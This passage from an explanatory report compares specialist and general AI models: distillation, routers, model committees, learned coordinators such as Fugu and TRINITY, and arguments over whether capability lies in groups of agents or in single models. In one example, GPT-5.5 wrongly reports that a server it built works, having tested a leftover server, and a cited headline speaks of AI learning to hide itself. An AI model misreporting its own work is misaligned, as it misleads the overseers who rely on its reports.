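Liang and colleagues got very different results with Kuaishou's specialists. Fine-tuning on correct answers recovered only 11% of the specialists' improvement, basic multi-teacher distillation 30%, and their own version of it 97%. The results probably differ mostly because these specialists had moved much further from their common start than specialists usually do in academic tests. But Liang and colleagues also used one learning rate for every method they trained. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best at a rate about five times that of on-policy distillation, so the 11% may be too low. The specialists' improvement was also small, from an average of 70.1 for the starting model to 73.7. The comparison did not include a model trained on all six fields together.

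Their version shows what goes wrong when specialists differ greatly. It starts the student from the averaged weights rather than the original model. The averaged model performs poorly as a final model, but its predictions of the likely next tokens match every teacher's more often. Before a final round of repairs, recovery was 91% with this starting point and 71% with the original model. The student trains on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model did not. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from losing what it already knows. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar extra teacher, which supervises 10% of the training.

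Specialists can also interfere with one another when their answers differ in length. *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains that the training procedure adds up its corrections over tokens, so a field with long answers has more influence than its number of questions suggests. At Kuaishou, answers averaged 5,400 tokens in agent tasks and 1,100 in perception, which would give the agent tasks about five times the influence. Weighting by tokens lowered the recovery from 91% to 61% and left the student worse than before even at the agent tasks.

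Combining specialists that share a starting model may not require training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a few hundred of the specialists' answers to calculate, layer by layer, the merged weights that best reproduce each specialist's internal signals. The merged model was close to each of its two sources and more accurate on average than either.

### Using the skills together

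Nearly all these tests measure one field at a time, but a general system has to combine its skills. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student model using one teacher model for programming and another for long documents. The student improved on tests of each skill. On questions about large bodies of code, which require both skills, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

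Across three such pairs of skills, the student scored within about 4% of its teachers on tests of each skill alone, but 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tests that combined them. Joint reinforcement learning on both skills left a similar gap, so the problem is not specific to distillation. The teachers were stronger outside models, and specialists trained from the student's own starting point might transfer more.

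Narrow training data also hurt the student within a single field. When a 32-billion-parameter model taught the student using standard sets of maths problems, the student nearly matched its teacher on the easier tests. On competition problems, however, it finished 3.7% below its own starting level, even though the teacher was better at them. In a further run on school-level problems, drawing a tenth of the questions from a more varied collection removed the loss. The student does not automatically learn what the specialists know about problems that the distillation never covered, so developers still need broad training data, as they do for any general model.

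### Specialist training as a stage

DeepSeek and Xiaomi train specialists in particular fields, as supporters of specialist models recommend, and then release the kind of general model that supporters of scaling want. To this extent, the two approaches are the same. Most users never see the specialists, which serve as teachers for the general model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* suggests using the finished general model as the starting point for the next, stronger set of teachers.

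The main advantage of splitting the work this way seems to be convenience. K2-Horizon's developers wanted to avoid having to keep joint reinforcement learning stable. Training one specialist takes less computation, and separate teams can work on separate clusters with settings that suit their field. The developers also described the work as preparation for joint training later. Joint training matched the specialists in Xie and colleagues' tests and came close in Ma and colleagues', so there is little evidence so far that a model must pass through a specialist stage to reach expert level.

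These methods also leave out much of the expertise that the specialist proposal was meant to capture. Merging requires specialists that share an architecture and were trained from the same starting model. On-policy distillation compares probabilities token by token, so in its usual form it needs teachers that share the student's vocabulary. Specialists trained from copies of one language model meet both conditions. AlphaFold has a different architecture and outputs the positions of atoms, so a developer cannot average its weights with a language model's or use it to score the language model's text. The developer can instead train the language model on AlphaFold's predictions or have it call AlphaFold as a separate program.

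## Choosing among separate models and combining their answers

Developers can also keep models such as Claude, GPT and AlphaFold separate and combine them when a request arrives. A router picks one model for each request. A committee of models can also answer the same request, with another model combining their answers. Or one general model can manage the request and call specialist models as tools.

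### How a router decides

A router weighs how well each model is likely to do against the cost of running it. It picks the model m with the highest value of

V · p_m(x) − c_m(x)

Here p_m(x) is the estimated chance that model m will answer request x correctly, V is what a correct answer is worth to the user, and c_m(x) is the cost of running the model on x. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a cheap model costs 1 cent per request, and a strong model costs 10 cents.

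| Request | Cheap model | Strong model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% right, net value 46.5 cents | 98% right, net value 39 cents | cheap |
| Hard | 40% right, net value 19 cents | 80% right, net value 30 cents | strong |

The strong model is worth the extra 9 cents only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 18 percentage points. If a correct answer were worth $10, a gain of one point would be enough, and the strong model should handle every request.

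If 70% of requests are easy, a system with a perfect router answers 90.5% of requests correctly at an average cost of 3.7 cents each, while the strong model alone answers 92.6% correctly at 10 cents each. If the router misclassifies one request in ten, the system's accuracy falls to 89.5% and its average cost rises to 4.1 cents.

This router saves money, but it cannot make the system more capable than the strong model, which is better at both kinds of request. Routing can do that only if the models have different strengths. If two models are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other's, and requests are evenly split between the fields, either model alone averages 75% and a perfect router reaches 90%. If they are right 85% of the time in the other's field, routing adds only 2.5 points.

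Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a router that chooses among leading commercial models. Sakana, a Tokyo company, ran every model in its pool several times on a large set of questions with known answers. It then trained a language model, Fugu, to predict from a question alone which models would do well. A small added layer uses Fugu's internal representation of the request to score each model. The choice causes little delay because Fugu doesn't have to write any text. In a second stage, the engineers tried slightly altered copies of the router on whole programming tasks and averaged the most successful ones. This trained the router to account for weaknesses that single questions had not revealed, such as some models planning well but being less reliable at editing files or using tools.

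Both stages reward only correct results, so Fugu learns the first term of the rule but not the second, which is cost. Cost matters more in Fugu Max, a later version that draws on more open and specialised models. According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), Fugu Max is designed to produce the best possible output at the lowest possible cost.

Routers can also choose models badly. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an older trained router that scored 28% on a set of general reasoning questions, compared with 32% for choosing a model at random.

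### Committees of models

A committee combines its members' answers, so it does not have to predict which model will be right. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the layered mixture-of-agents method. Its committee of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions in which a language model judges the answers, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%. But the committee ran many models for each answer and was compared with a single run of GPT-4 Omni, which was not a member, so the result does not show that mixing models was better than using the best member repeatedly.

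In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with a two-layer version. The best of six models scored 53.1% alone, and combining answers from all six raised the score to 59.1%. With Self-MoA, their method of combining six answers from the best model, the score was 65.7%. The same model combined the answers in both cases. Both methods used six answers, but the models differed in size and therefore in cost.

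They also tried three small models: one general, one for code and one for mathematics. The table compares the best of their 13 mixed committees with systems that use the strongest model for each subject.

| Method | Knowledge | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model for everything, one answer | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Best mixed committee, six answers combined | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
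| Strongest model for each subject, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |
| Strongest model for each subject, six answers combined | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% | 63.8% |

The mixed committee is a reasonable choice when the subject of a question is unknown. It beat six combined answers from the code model, the best of the three models overall, by 0.35 points. But a single answer from the right specialist beat the committee, which made seven model calls. Subjects this different are also easy to recognise. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish four benchmarks using the internal signals of a very small language model.

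Mixed committees do poorly when weak members' answers mislead the model that combines them. Across about 70 committees, Li and colleagues found that members' accuracy and variety both helped, but accuracy helped more. An increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety. In another test, they started by combining 30 answers from one model. Adding a second, equally good model raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

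Today's leading models are closer to each other in quality than the models in these tests were, which should favour mixing them. But they tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model can add.

### Coordinators that learn whom to ask

Newer systems learn which models to use and how to combine them. TRINITY, also from Sakana, has a coordinator with 0.6 billion parameters, of which Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000. On each of up to five turns, the coordinator picks one of seven models and assigns it to plan, do the work or check the result. The process stops early if a model assigned to check accepts the answer.

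In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write a whole plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the model that should follow it, and a list of the earlier results that model may read. During training, the Conductor received a reward of 1 for a plan that led to a correct answer, 0.5 for a usable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 0 for a plan the software could not read. Fugu-Ultra, the slower version of Fugu, applies this method to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

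The table averages the published scores. Its last column uses the best member's score on each benchmark, which could be achieved by using a fixed list to send all programming questions to one model and all science questions to another.

| System | Benchmarks | Combined system | Best single member | Best member for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 4 | 70.4 | 66.0 (GPT-5) | 69.1 |
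| Conductor | 7 | 77.3 | 74.8 (GPT-5) | 75.8 |
| Fugu | 11 | 71.9 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | 72.8 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 11 | 74.4 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | 72.8 |

All four systems beat their best single member on average. But a fixed list of the best model for each test would have provided about 70% of TRINITY's gain and at least 40% of the Conductor's and Fugu-Ultra's, and it would have outperformed Fugu. This comparison slightly favors the list, because its models are chosen using the results. Even so, much of the coordinators' gain seems to come from matching tasks to the models that are good at them.

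TRINITY's comparison controls best for the amount of computation used. The single models in the table had the same roles and limit on turns, and TRINITY also beat single models allowed five times as many tokens per answer. However, the main tests limited each answer to 4,096 tokens and used minimal reasoning, which is not how people use these models on hard problems. Without the token limit, TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and GPT-5 alone scored 83.8%. TRINITY scored 82.3% when limited to two turns, so it needed more turns to beat GPT-5.

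The Conductor's comparison includes the best single models at maximum reasoning effort but does not equalise cost, since a plan can call up to five models. In a fairer test, the Conductor also beat single models that revised their answers up to five times.

Sakana AI did not match costs for either version of Fugu. Most of the single models' scores came from their own developers, who may have used a different harness. The results were uneven:

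| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
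| MRCRv2 (finding facts in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu scored ten points below Opus 4.8 on software repair, although it could have sent every request to Opus 4.8. Either it often chose a weaker model or the difference in harness had a large effect. Fugu-Ultra did better on that benchmark, but it effectively tied with the best single model in a test of improving a small language model's training. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781, where lower is better. Each had only three runs, and the gap between them was smaller than the spread of 0.0019 between Fugu-Ultra's own runs.

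Some of the records show models correcting each other. Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 build a server for software packages, and GPT-5.5 tested it and reported that it worked. Opus 4.8 then found that the test had reached a different server, left over from earlier, and listed other faults for GPT-5.5 to fix. On a question about a video game, two models each made a different mistake, and a third call combined the correct parts of their answers. Neither a router that sends each question to one model nor a vote among models can make corrections like these.

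It is unclear how slow and expensive Fugu-Ultra is in ordinary use. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected early users' reports. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called it "incredibly slow", and another user used up a five-hour allowance on one prompt. But in a test of building a simple game, Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, though the tester preferred the game Opus made.

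### Specialist models as tools

The models in these pools are mostly good at the same things, so even perfect coordination can improve results only to a limited extent. Adding specialists in tasks that language models do badly could help much more. On questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, GPT-5.5 would gain about 46 points by passing every question to Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Preview. That is roughly ten times Fugu-Ultra's largest gain over the best model in its pool.

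When a general model calls a specialist as a tool, the general model stays in control of the task. Suppose a biologist asks where a drug might bind to a protein. The general model has to recognise that it needs the protein's structure and send AlphaFold the right amino acid sequence. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms, and the general model interprets them, perhaps together with published experiments. If the general model gets each of its three steps right 95% of the time, and AlphaFold's prediction is good enough 90% of the time, the process succeeds 77% of the time. The specialist therefore helps only if the general model has enough knowledge of the field to send it the right input and interpret the result.

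Gu describes choosing among tools and subordinate agents as an open engineering problem, in which the typical failures are wrong routing and poorly combined skills. The Sakana papers provide little evidence of how well such routing works with scientific specialists, because their workers are language models. Xu and colleagues note that TRINITY can plan tool use but cannot carry it out.

### The theoretical case for separate agents

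Liao and colleagues argue that systems of specialists must eventually outperform any single model. They report no experiments, so the argument depends on its assumptions.

They start with a single model that faces K different tasks. It has one set of weights, θ, and training minimises the average loss over all the tasks, while a specialist minimises the loss on its own. If the specialists' best weights differ, the single model has to settle for a compromise. For a model with only one weight, the extra loss is roughly

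Σ (α_k / 2) · H_k · (θ − θ_k)²

Here α_k is how common task k is, θ_k is the best weight for that task, and H_k measures how sharply the loss rises away from θ_k. Liao and colleagues call this penalty the Average Trap.

Suppose the model outputs its only weight, θ, and the right output is 0 for task A and 2 for task B. The best compromise is 1, which is wrong for both. But a model with a second weight, v, could output θ + v·t, where t is 0 for task A and 1 for task B. With θ = 0 and v = 2, its output is right for both tasks. The penalty therefore applies to a model that is too small or cannot distinguish the tasks, and large language models can usually identify the task from the request. Training on different tasks can still cause conflicts in practice, but they may be mild, since joint training performed nearly as well as the specialists in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

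The sample-efficiency argument compares how much training data each system needs. Let D be the number of independent ways in which inputs can vary across all tasks, and d the much smaller number within one task. Liao and colleagues calculate that the data needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to ε^(−D) for a single model and to K^d · ε^(−d) for a router with K specialists. With D = 10, d = 2, K = 5 and a target error of 0.1, the single model needs 10 billion examples and the specialists need 2,500.

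Liao and colleagues get this enormous gain by assuming that real inputs lie in K small regions, each with only d ways to vary, but calculating the single model's needs as though inputs could lie anywhere in the full D-dimensional space. A single model that sees the same data does not have to cover the empty space. Even a simple program that copies the answer from the most similar training example would improve at the rate set by d, without a router or separate agents, because when the regions are well separated, that example nearly always comes from the same task. The calculation also assumes unlimited parameters, which would remove the Average Trap.

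Real tasks also overlap. Writing a legal contract and explaining a medical result both require grammar, logic and knowledge of what people want. Liao and colleagues allow for this with a number γ, the share of a task's features that all the tasks have in common. The ratio of the data the specialists need to the data the single model needs is then proportional to

K^d · ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

They conclude that the advantage remains exponential for any γ below 1, which is true only as the target error approaches zero. In the example above, with 90% overlap and the formula's unknown constants left out, the specialists need about four times *more* data than the single model.

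The paper's treatment of routing is more realistic. The loss from bad routing is the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the harm that choice does. For a neural-network router, the upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice grows with the square root of K/N, where K is the number of specialists and N is the amount of router training data. Going from 10 specialists to 40 therefore doubles the bound unless the router also gets four times as much data. A wrong choice does more harm when specialists have little in common, which is also when correct routing is most valuable.

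Liao and colleagues infer that there is a best number of agents, beyond which routing errors outweigh the gain from specialisation. This is plausible, but their formula does not establish it, because the term they say falls as agents are added is proportional to the number of agents, K. The term therefore rises unless dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler.

They then extend the theory from a router to a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of which agents pass results to which others, without loops. The Conductor's plans have this form, since each step can read only earlier ones. An agent's mistake matters in proportion to how strongly the final result depends on its output. If each of two later agents enlarges the errors it receives by half, a mistake by the first agent is 2.25 times as large at the end. A checker that lets through only a fifth of the error reduces that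 to 0.45. Adding up these weights for every agent gives a number, C(G), and the system's total error is about

C(G) · (N/K)^(−1/d)

where N is now the total training data and each agent gets an equal share. This supports some sensible advice, such as putting critics after long chains of work and votes before important decisions. But the theorem that specialists win requires only that C(G) be finite, which is true of almost any fixed group of agents. A badly organised group can satisfy this condition and still lose to a single agent at any realistic amount of data. Liao and colleagues also accept that a mixture-of-experts model corresponds to the routing stage of their theory, so one network can make at least some of these divisions internally.

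## Whether the ability lies in the group or in the model

Liao and colleagues theorize that separate agents must eventually outperform a single model, but Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, attributes the Navier–Stokes proof mostly to the model. Researchers at Google argue instead that intelligence has always come from groups, and they have looked for evidence of this inside single models.

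### The case for the model

Brown discussed the Navier–Stokes proof on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026, the week after OpenAI announced it. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己”*, Brown said the main reason for the result was a general and very strong model. He said the use of many agents was eye-catching and might get too much credit, but contributed at most 10%. 林's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (2026) also ties the figure to the 10,000 agents used on that one problem. Imas and colleagues apply it much more broadly, to recent breakthroughs in general.

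Brown's remark is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, because his job gives him good reason to credit groups and OpenAI made teams of agents part of its main product line on 29 September. But it is a personal estimate, and no published calculation supports it. In the same interview, which Patel published, Brown said nobody has very good science on groups of this size.

One of Brown's forecasts allows for a larger figure. He observed that the mathematics problems models could solve were getting about ten times harder each year, measured by how long a human mathematician needs. They went from school problems that take 5 seconds to olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. On that trend, he expected models to solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2028. A solution one and a half to two years early is ahead of the trend by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. The model may have improved faster than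 the trend, or the thousands of agents may have supplied much of that factor. OpenAI reported no single-agent run that could show which explanation is right.

Brown's reasons for putting the model first are easier to check than the percentage. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting much better at it, and that letting GPT-2, a 2019 model, reason for longer would likewise have gained almost nothing.

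Matching one strong model on a long task can take a very large number of weak agents. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and a strong model gets each step right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. The strong model completes the proof in 12% of attempts and the weak one in about one in a million. It would take roughly 136,000 weak agents, working independently, to have the same chance of producing a correct proof as one attempt by the strong model, or about 16 billion if the proof had 40 steps. Somebody would still have to find the correct proof among their attempts.

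This argument fails if the agents can check each step separately. The weak model then needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all, and a modest group could finish quickly. A group of weak agents can therefore do well at work with reliable intermediate tests, such as some kinds of programming. It does badly when errors show up only in the final result, or when no member can do one of the steps.

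The experiments also mostly suggest that the ability lies in the model. Gemp and colleagues' markets of cheap agents scored below one stronger agent, and the results of Anthropic's groups depended heavily on the model they used.

### Scaffolds that stronger models make unnecessary

In the 2025 interview, Brown also warned against relying too heavily on routers and on scaffolds, the software that engineers build around a model. Web Directions' *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a summary of the conversation, reports that he expects a single, very capable model to make routers obsolete. Reasoning models are a precedent, since they do in one call much of what used to take several. Before o1, engineers often chained calls to a model to make it plan, answer and then check its answer.

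Brown similarly complained that many earlier approaches to multi-agent AI, his own field, were heuristic and had not followed the bitter lesson, Sutton's argument for general methods that improve with more computation.

Eighteen months later, the prediction has come only partly true. Vals AI found no significant gain from teams at maximum reasoning effort, which fits the prediction. But Sakana's coordinators beat the best model in their pool on several tests, and companies have put more software around their models since 2025. The parts that become unnecessary seem to be those that compensate for a weakness in the model, such as a fixed instruction to check its work. A stronger model still needs software to reach a company's files or to run on a hundred machines at once.

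### The case for institutions

Brown also makes one of the best-known arguments for groups. People in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as people today but could not build semiconductors or nuclear reactors. He told Latent Space that people can do so now because billions of them cooperated and competed over thousands of years and built up a civilisation. He called current AIs "the cavemen of AI" and expects a civilisation of them could do far more than any AI can now. This is consistent with his 10% estimate, since cooperation that brings a large benefit over centuries could bring a small one over 88 hours.

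In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, say the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind that improves itself is almost certainly wrong. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence produced a new kind of social unit instead of a better individual brain. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate across generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than the scribe.

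They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. They want similar roles for AI. They also imagine an agent that splits into copies when it meets a hard problem, lets the copies argue, and then merges them. Some of the copies could split in turn.

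The history is less one-sided than the essay suggests. It cites the growth of primate intelligence with the size of the social group, but on the usual version of that hypothesis, group life favoured individuals with larger brains. Human institutions also need human brains, and no other ape has built comparable ones. The comparison with cavemen also has a weakness, because a Stone Age child had no access to later knowledge, whereas developers train language models on a large part of what civilisation has written. Evans and colleagues make this point when they describe each parameter as a compressed residue of human communication. If so, a single model already contains much of what institutions took thousands of years to produce, and new institutions would have to add to that.

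### Societies of thought

Part of the essay rests on an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked why reasoning models are better than ordinary models at hard problems. Their answer is that the written reasoning comes to resemble a conversation between people who disagree.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including one built from the same base as each reasoning model. Another language model then read the reasoning and counted four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between viewpoints, and reconciling them. After controlling for reasoning length and problem difficulty, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage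 points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. They reported a significant increase in open conflict only for QwQ-32B.

On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included objections to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, and it considered alternatives. The ordinary model's reasoning included no corrections, and its answer was wrong. The judging model also divided each text into "voices" and rated their personalities. In the reasoning models, the voices differed more in agreeableness and anxiety but were more uniformly conscientious. To check the judging model, the researchers had it identify the speakers in transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two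 speakers and 69% with four.

These comparisons show only that conversation and accuracy occur together, so the researchers also intervened in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise. They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, which required combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

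| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise feature doubled accuracy and increased all four conversational behaviours. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature also raised accuracy, by about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature. Weakening the surprise feature made the reasoning flatter and less conversational but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so most of the model's existing ability did not depend on it. Strengthening the feature also led the model to check its result about six more times per puzzle. This checking, which a single reasoner can also do, may explain much of the improvement.

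In the last experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the puzzles with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the "voices" mostly competed.

Other copies first learned from example solutions, written either as dialogues between characters or as monologues, and then practised in the same way. After 40 steps of practice, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles and those trained on monologues 28%. With a different small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Both sets of examples covered the same problems and had correct answers, but the dialogues may have contained more checking and more alternatives.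 If so, the benefit came from the content rather than the social form. In the first of the two models, a copy given no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

The causal experiments in this work used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and on spotting false headlines, while the results for DeepSeek-R1 are correlations. Evans and colleagues' summary, that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage" on hard reasoning tasks, is therefore too strong.

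### What an internal dialogue implies

If the study is right that good reasoning takes the form of an argument, that supports the many-agent view's claim that disagreement helps a system find errors, but counts against its claim that the disagreement needs separate agents. All the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning come from one set of weights and share one context window, so they don't have to summarise their findings for each other. By Tran and Kiela's information argument, this is an advantage over a group of separate agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced the dialogue without anyone designing a team.

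Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. That choice matters less for predicting what a system can do than the differences between inner voices and separate agents. Voices in one text have to take turns, so they cannot work faster than a single agent. They have no private documents, and they share the same learned knowledge. If an error is firmly established in that knowledge, every voice is likely to repeat it. Separate agents avoid the first two limits even when they are copies of one model, but only a different model or new evidence can do much to correct shared errors.

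The study also suggests why external debate has often been disappointing. If a reasoning model already generates an internal debate, a debate among copies repeats work each copy has already done. Debate should then help ordinary models more than reasoning models, which researchers could test by giving both kinds the same number of tokens. Evans and colleagues respond that a reasoning model still produces a single conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, while effective human groups also have hierarchy and divide up the work. They want models that can hold several discussions in parallel, which would make it even harder to distinguish one agent from many.

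### How groups and models improve each other

When a group of agents finds a proof, repairs a program or writes a useful tool, developers often train a single model on the result. That model may then do alone, and with fewer tokens, what previously took a group. The Go program AlphaZero improved similarly. It searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict the moves the search selected, and then searched again with the better network.

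Genewein and colleagues call this cultural self-improvement, because its human equivalents are textbooks and tools. They distinguish it from improvements to an AI's design and from cooperative improvement, in which specialisation saves resources that the group then uses to grow further. As an example of the need for cooperation, they note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, however many books he owned.

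Gains from cooperation can compound. If specialisation lets a group do the same work with 20% less computation, it can do 25% more work with the original amount, and five such rounds would triple its output. But if coordination takes up a fifth of the larger group's capacity each round, the gain disappears. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this mechanism will matter much for AI, since today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

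Training on a group's results works best when there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. Careless training on a model's own output can make later models worse. Brown raised a related problem with self-play, in which AIs improve by competing against each other. In two-player games such as Go and chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can reliably beat. Mathematics has no opposing side, and Brown expects self-play to produce very strange behaviour there.

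Better models make better groups, as Anthropic's tests that divided facts among agents show. In their economic model, Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a trait of each agent, like coding skill. Much of what looks like a group's ability would then lie in its members' weights. A developer who trains a model to write clearer messages improves both the model and the group.

### Compatible paths beyond AGI

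*From AGI to ASI*, first published by Genewein and colleagues in June 2026 and since revised, treats the rival proposals as compatible. It describes four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models with more computation and data; new kinds of algorithms; groups of agents; and AI that improves AI. Several can advance at once, and progress on one may speed up the others. Groups of agents might go far beyond human level even if individual systems got stuck near it, for instance because they could not form new concepts from raw data.

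They describe groups with very different structures. A fully automated company might have goals and beliefs that none of its agents has individually, and a market might coordinate agents through prices. Copies could also accept much more central control than people can. A human chief executive relies on layers of managers, but an AI one could almost literally talk to every employee. Less information would be lost between layers, though the executive would still need enough computation to read all the replies.

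Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles for groups. Communication and coordination take up more resources as a group grows. A false but persuasive idea can spread from agent to agent, and faulty or hostile members can mislead the rest. In mixed groups, people may be unable to keep up with agents that read and write far faster. Researchers also don't understand well how the behaviour of a large group arises from that of its members, so they cannot yet predict what a larger group will do.

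The proposals become compatible at AGI, when every member of the group already has roughly human ability. Before then they compete, at least for money and researchers, and a developer must decide whether to use additional computation to train a better model or to run more copies of the current one.

### An experiment to separate the two

A percentage like Brown's would be hard to determine even with perfect data, because how much a group adds depends on the model. The scores below are invented to show the problem.

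| | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10% |
| Newer model | 40% | 60% |

Moving from the older model alone to a group of the newer one adds 55 points. If the developer changes the model first, the new model adds 35 points and the group adds 20, or 36% of the total. If the developer forms the group first, the group adds 5 points, or 9%, and the new model adds 50. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 15 points because forming a group helps the newer model more than the older one, so those points can't be credited to the model or the group alone.

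An informative experiment would therefore fill in all four cells, preferably with more than two models. The single agent would need as many tokens as the group and a way to clear its context window. A second control would run independent copies and choose among their answers. Since most models have been trained only to work alone, the experiment would also need two versions of each, one trained in groups and one trained alone, with the same amount of computation. General Reasoning lacked the resources for that comparison with Avalon-M1.

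The tasks should be new, hard enough that no cell scores near 100%, and varied in how easily agents can divide them. With 400 tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error on the combined effect (the 15 points above) would be about 5 points if the four sets of results were independent. Giving every system the same tasks would usually reduce that error.

As a further test, the researchers would train a single agent on the group's successful work and then give it new problems. If the agent kept any of the group's gain, that part would now be in the model. The rest would have depended on something the group did at the time, such as reading many sources at once.

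The hardest problems would take the longest to test in this way. One agent would need about a century to put in the hours that 10,000 agents spent on Navier–Stokes. The simpler Euler problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. A single agent could put in the same total hours in seven months, and a group of ten could do so in three weeks. A new problem of that size, whose solution no model has seen, would make a practical test.
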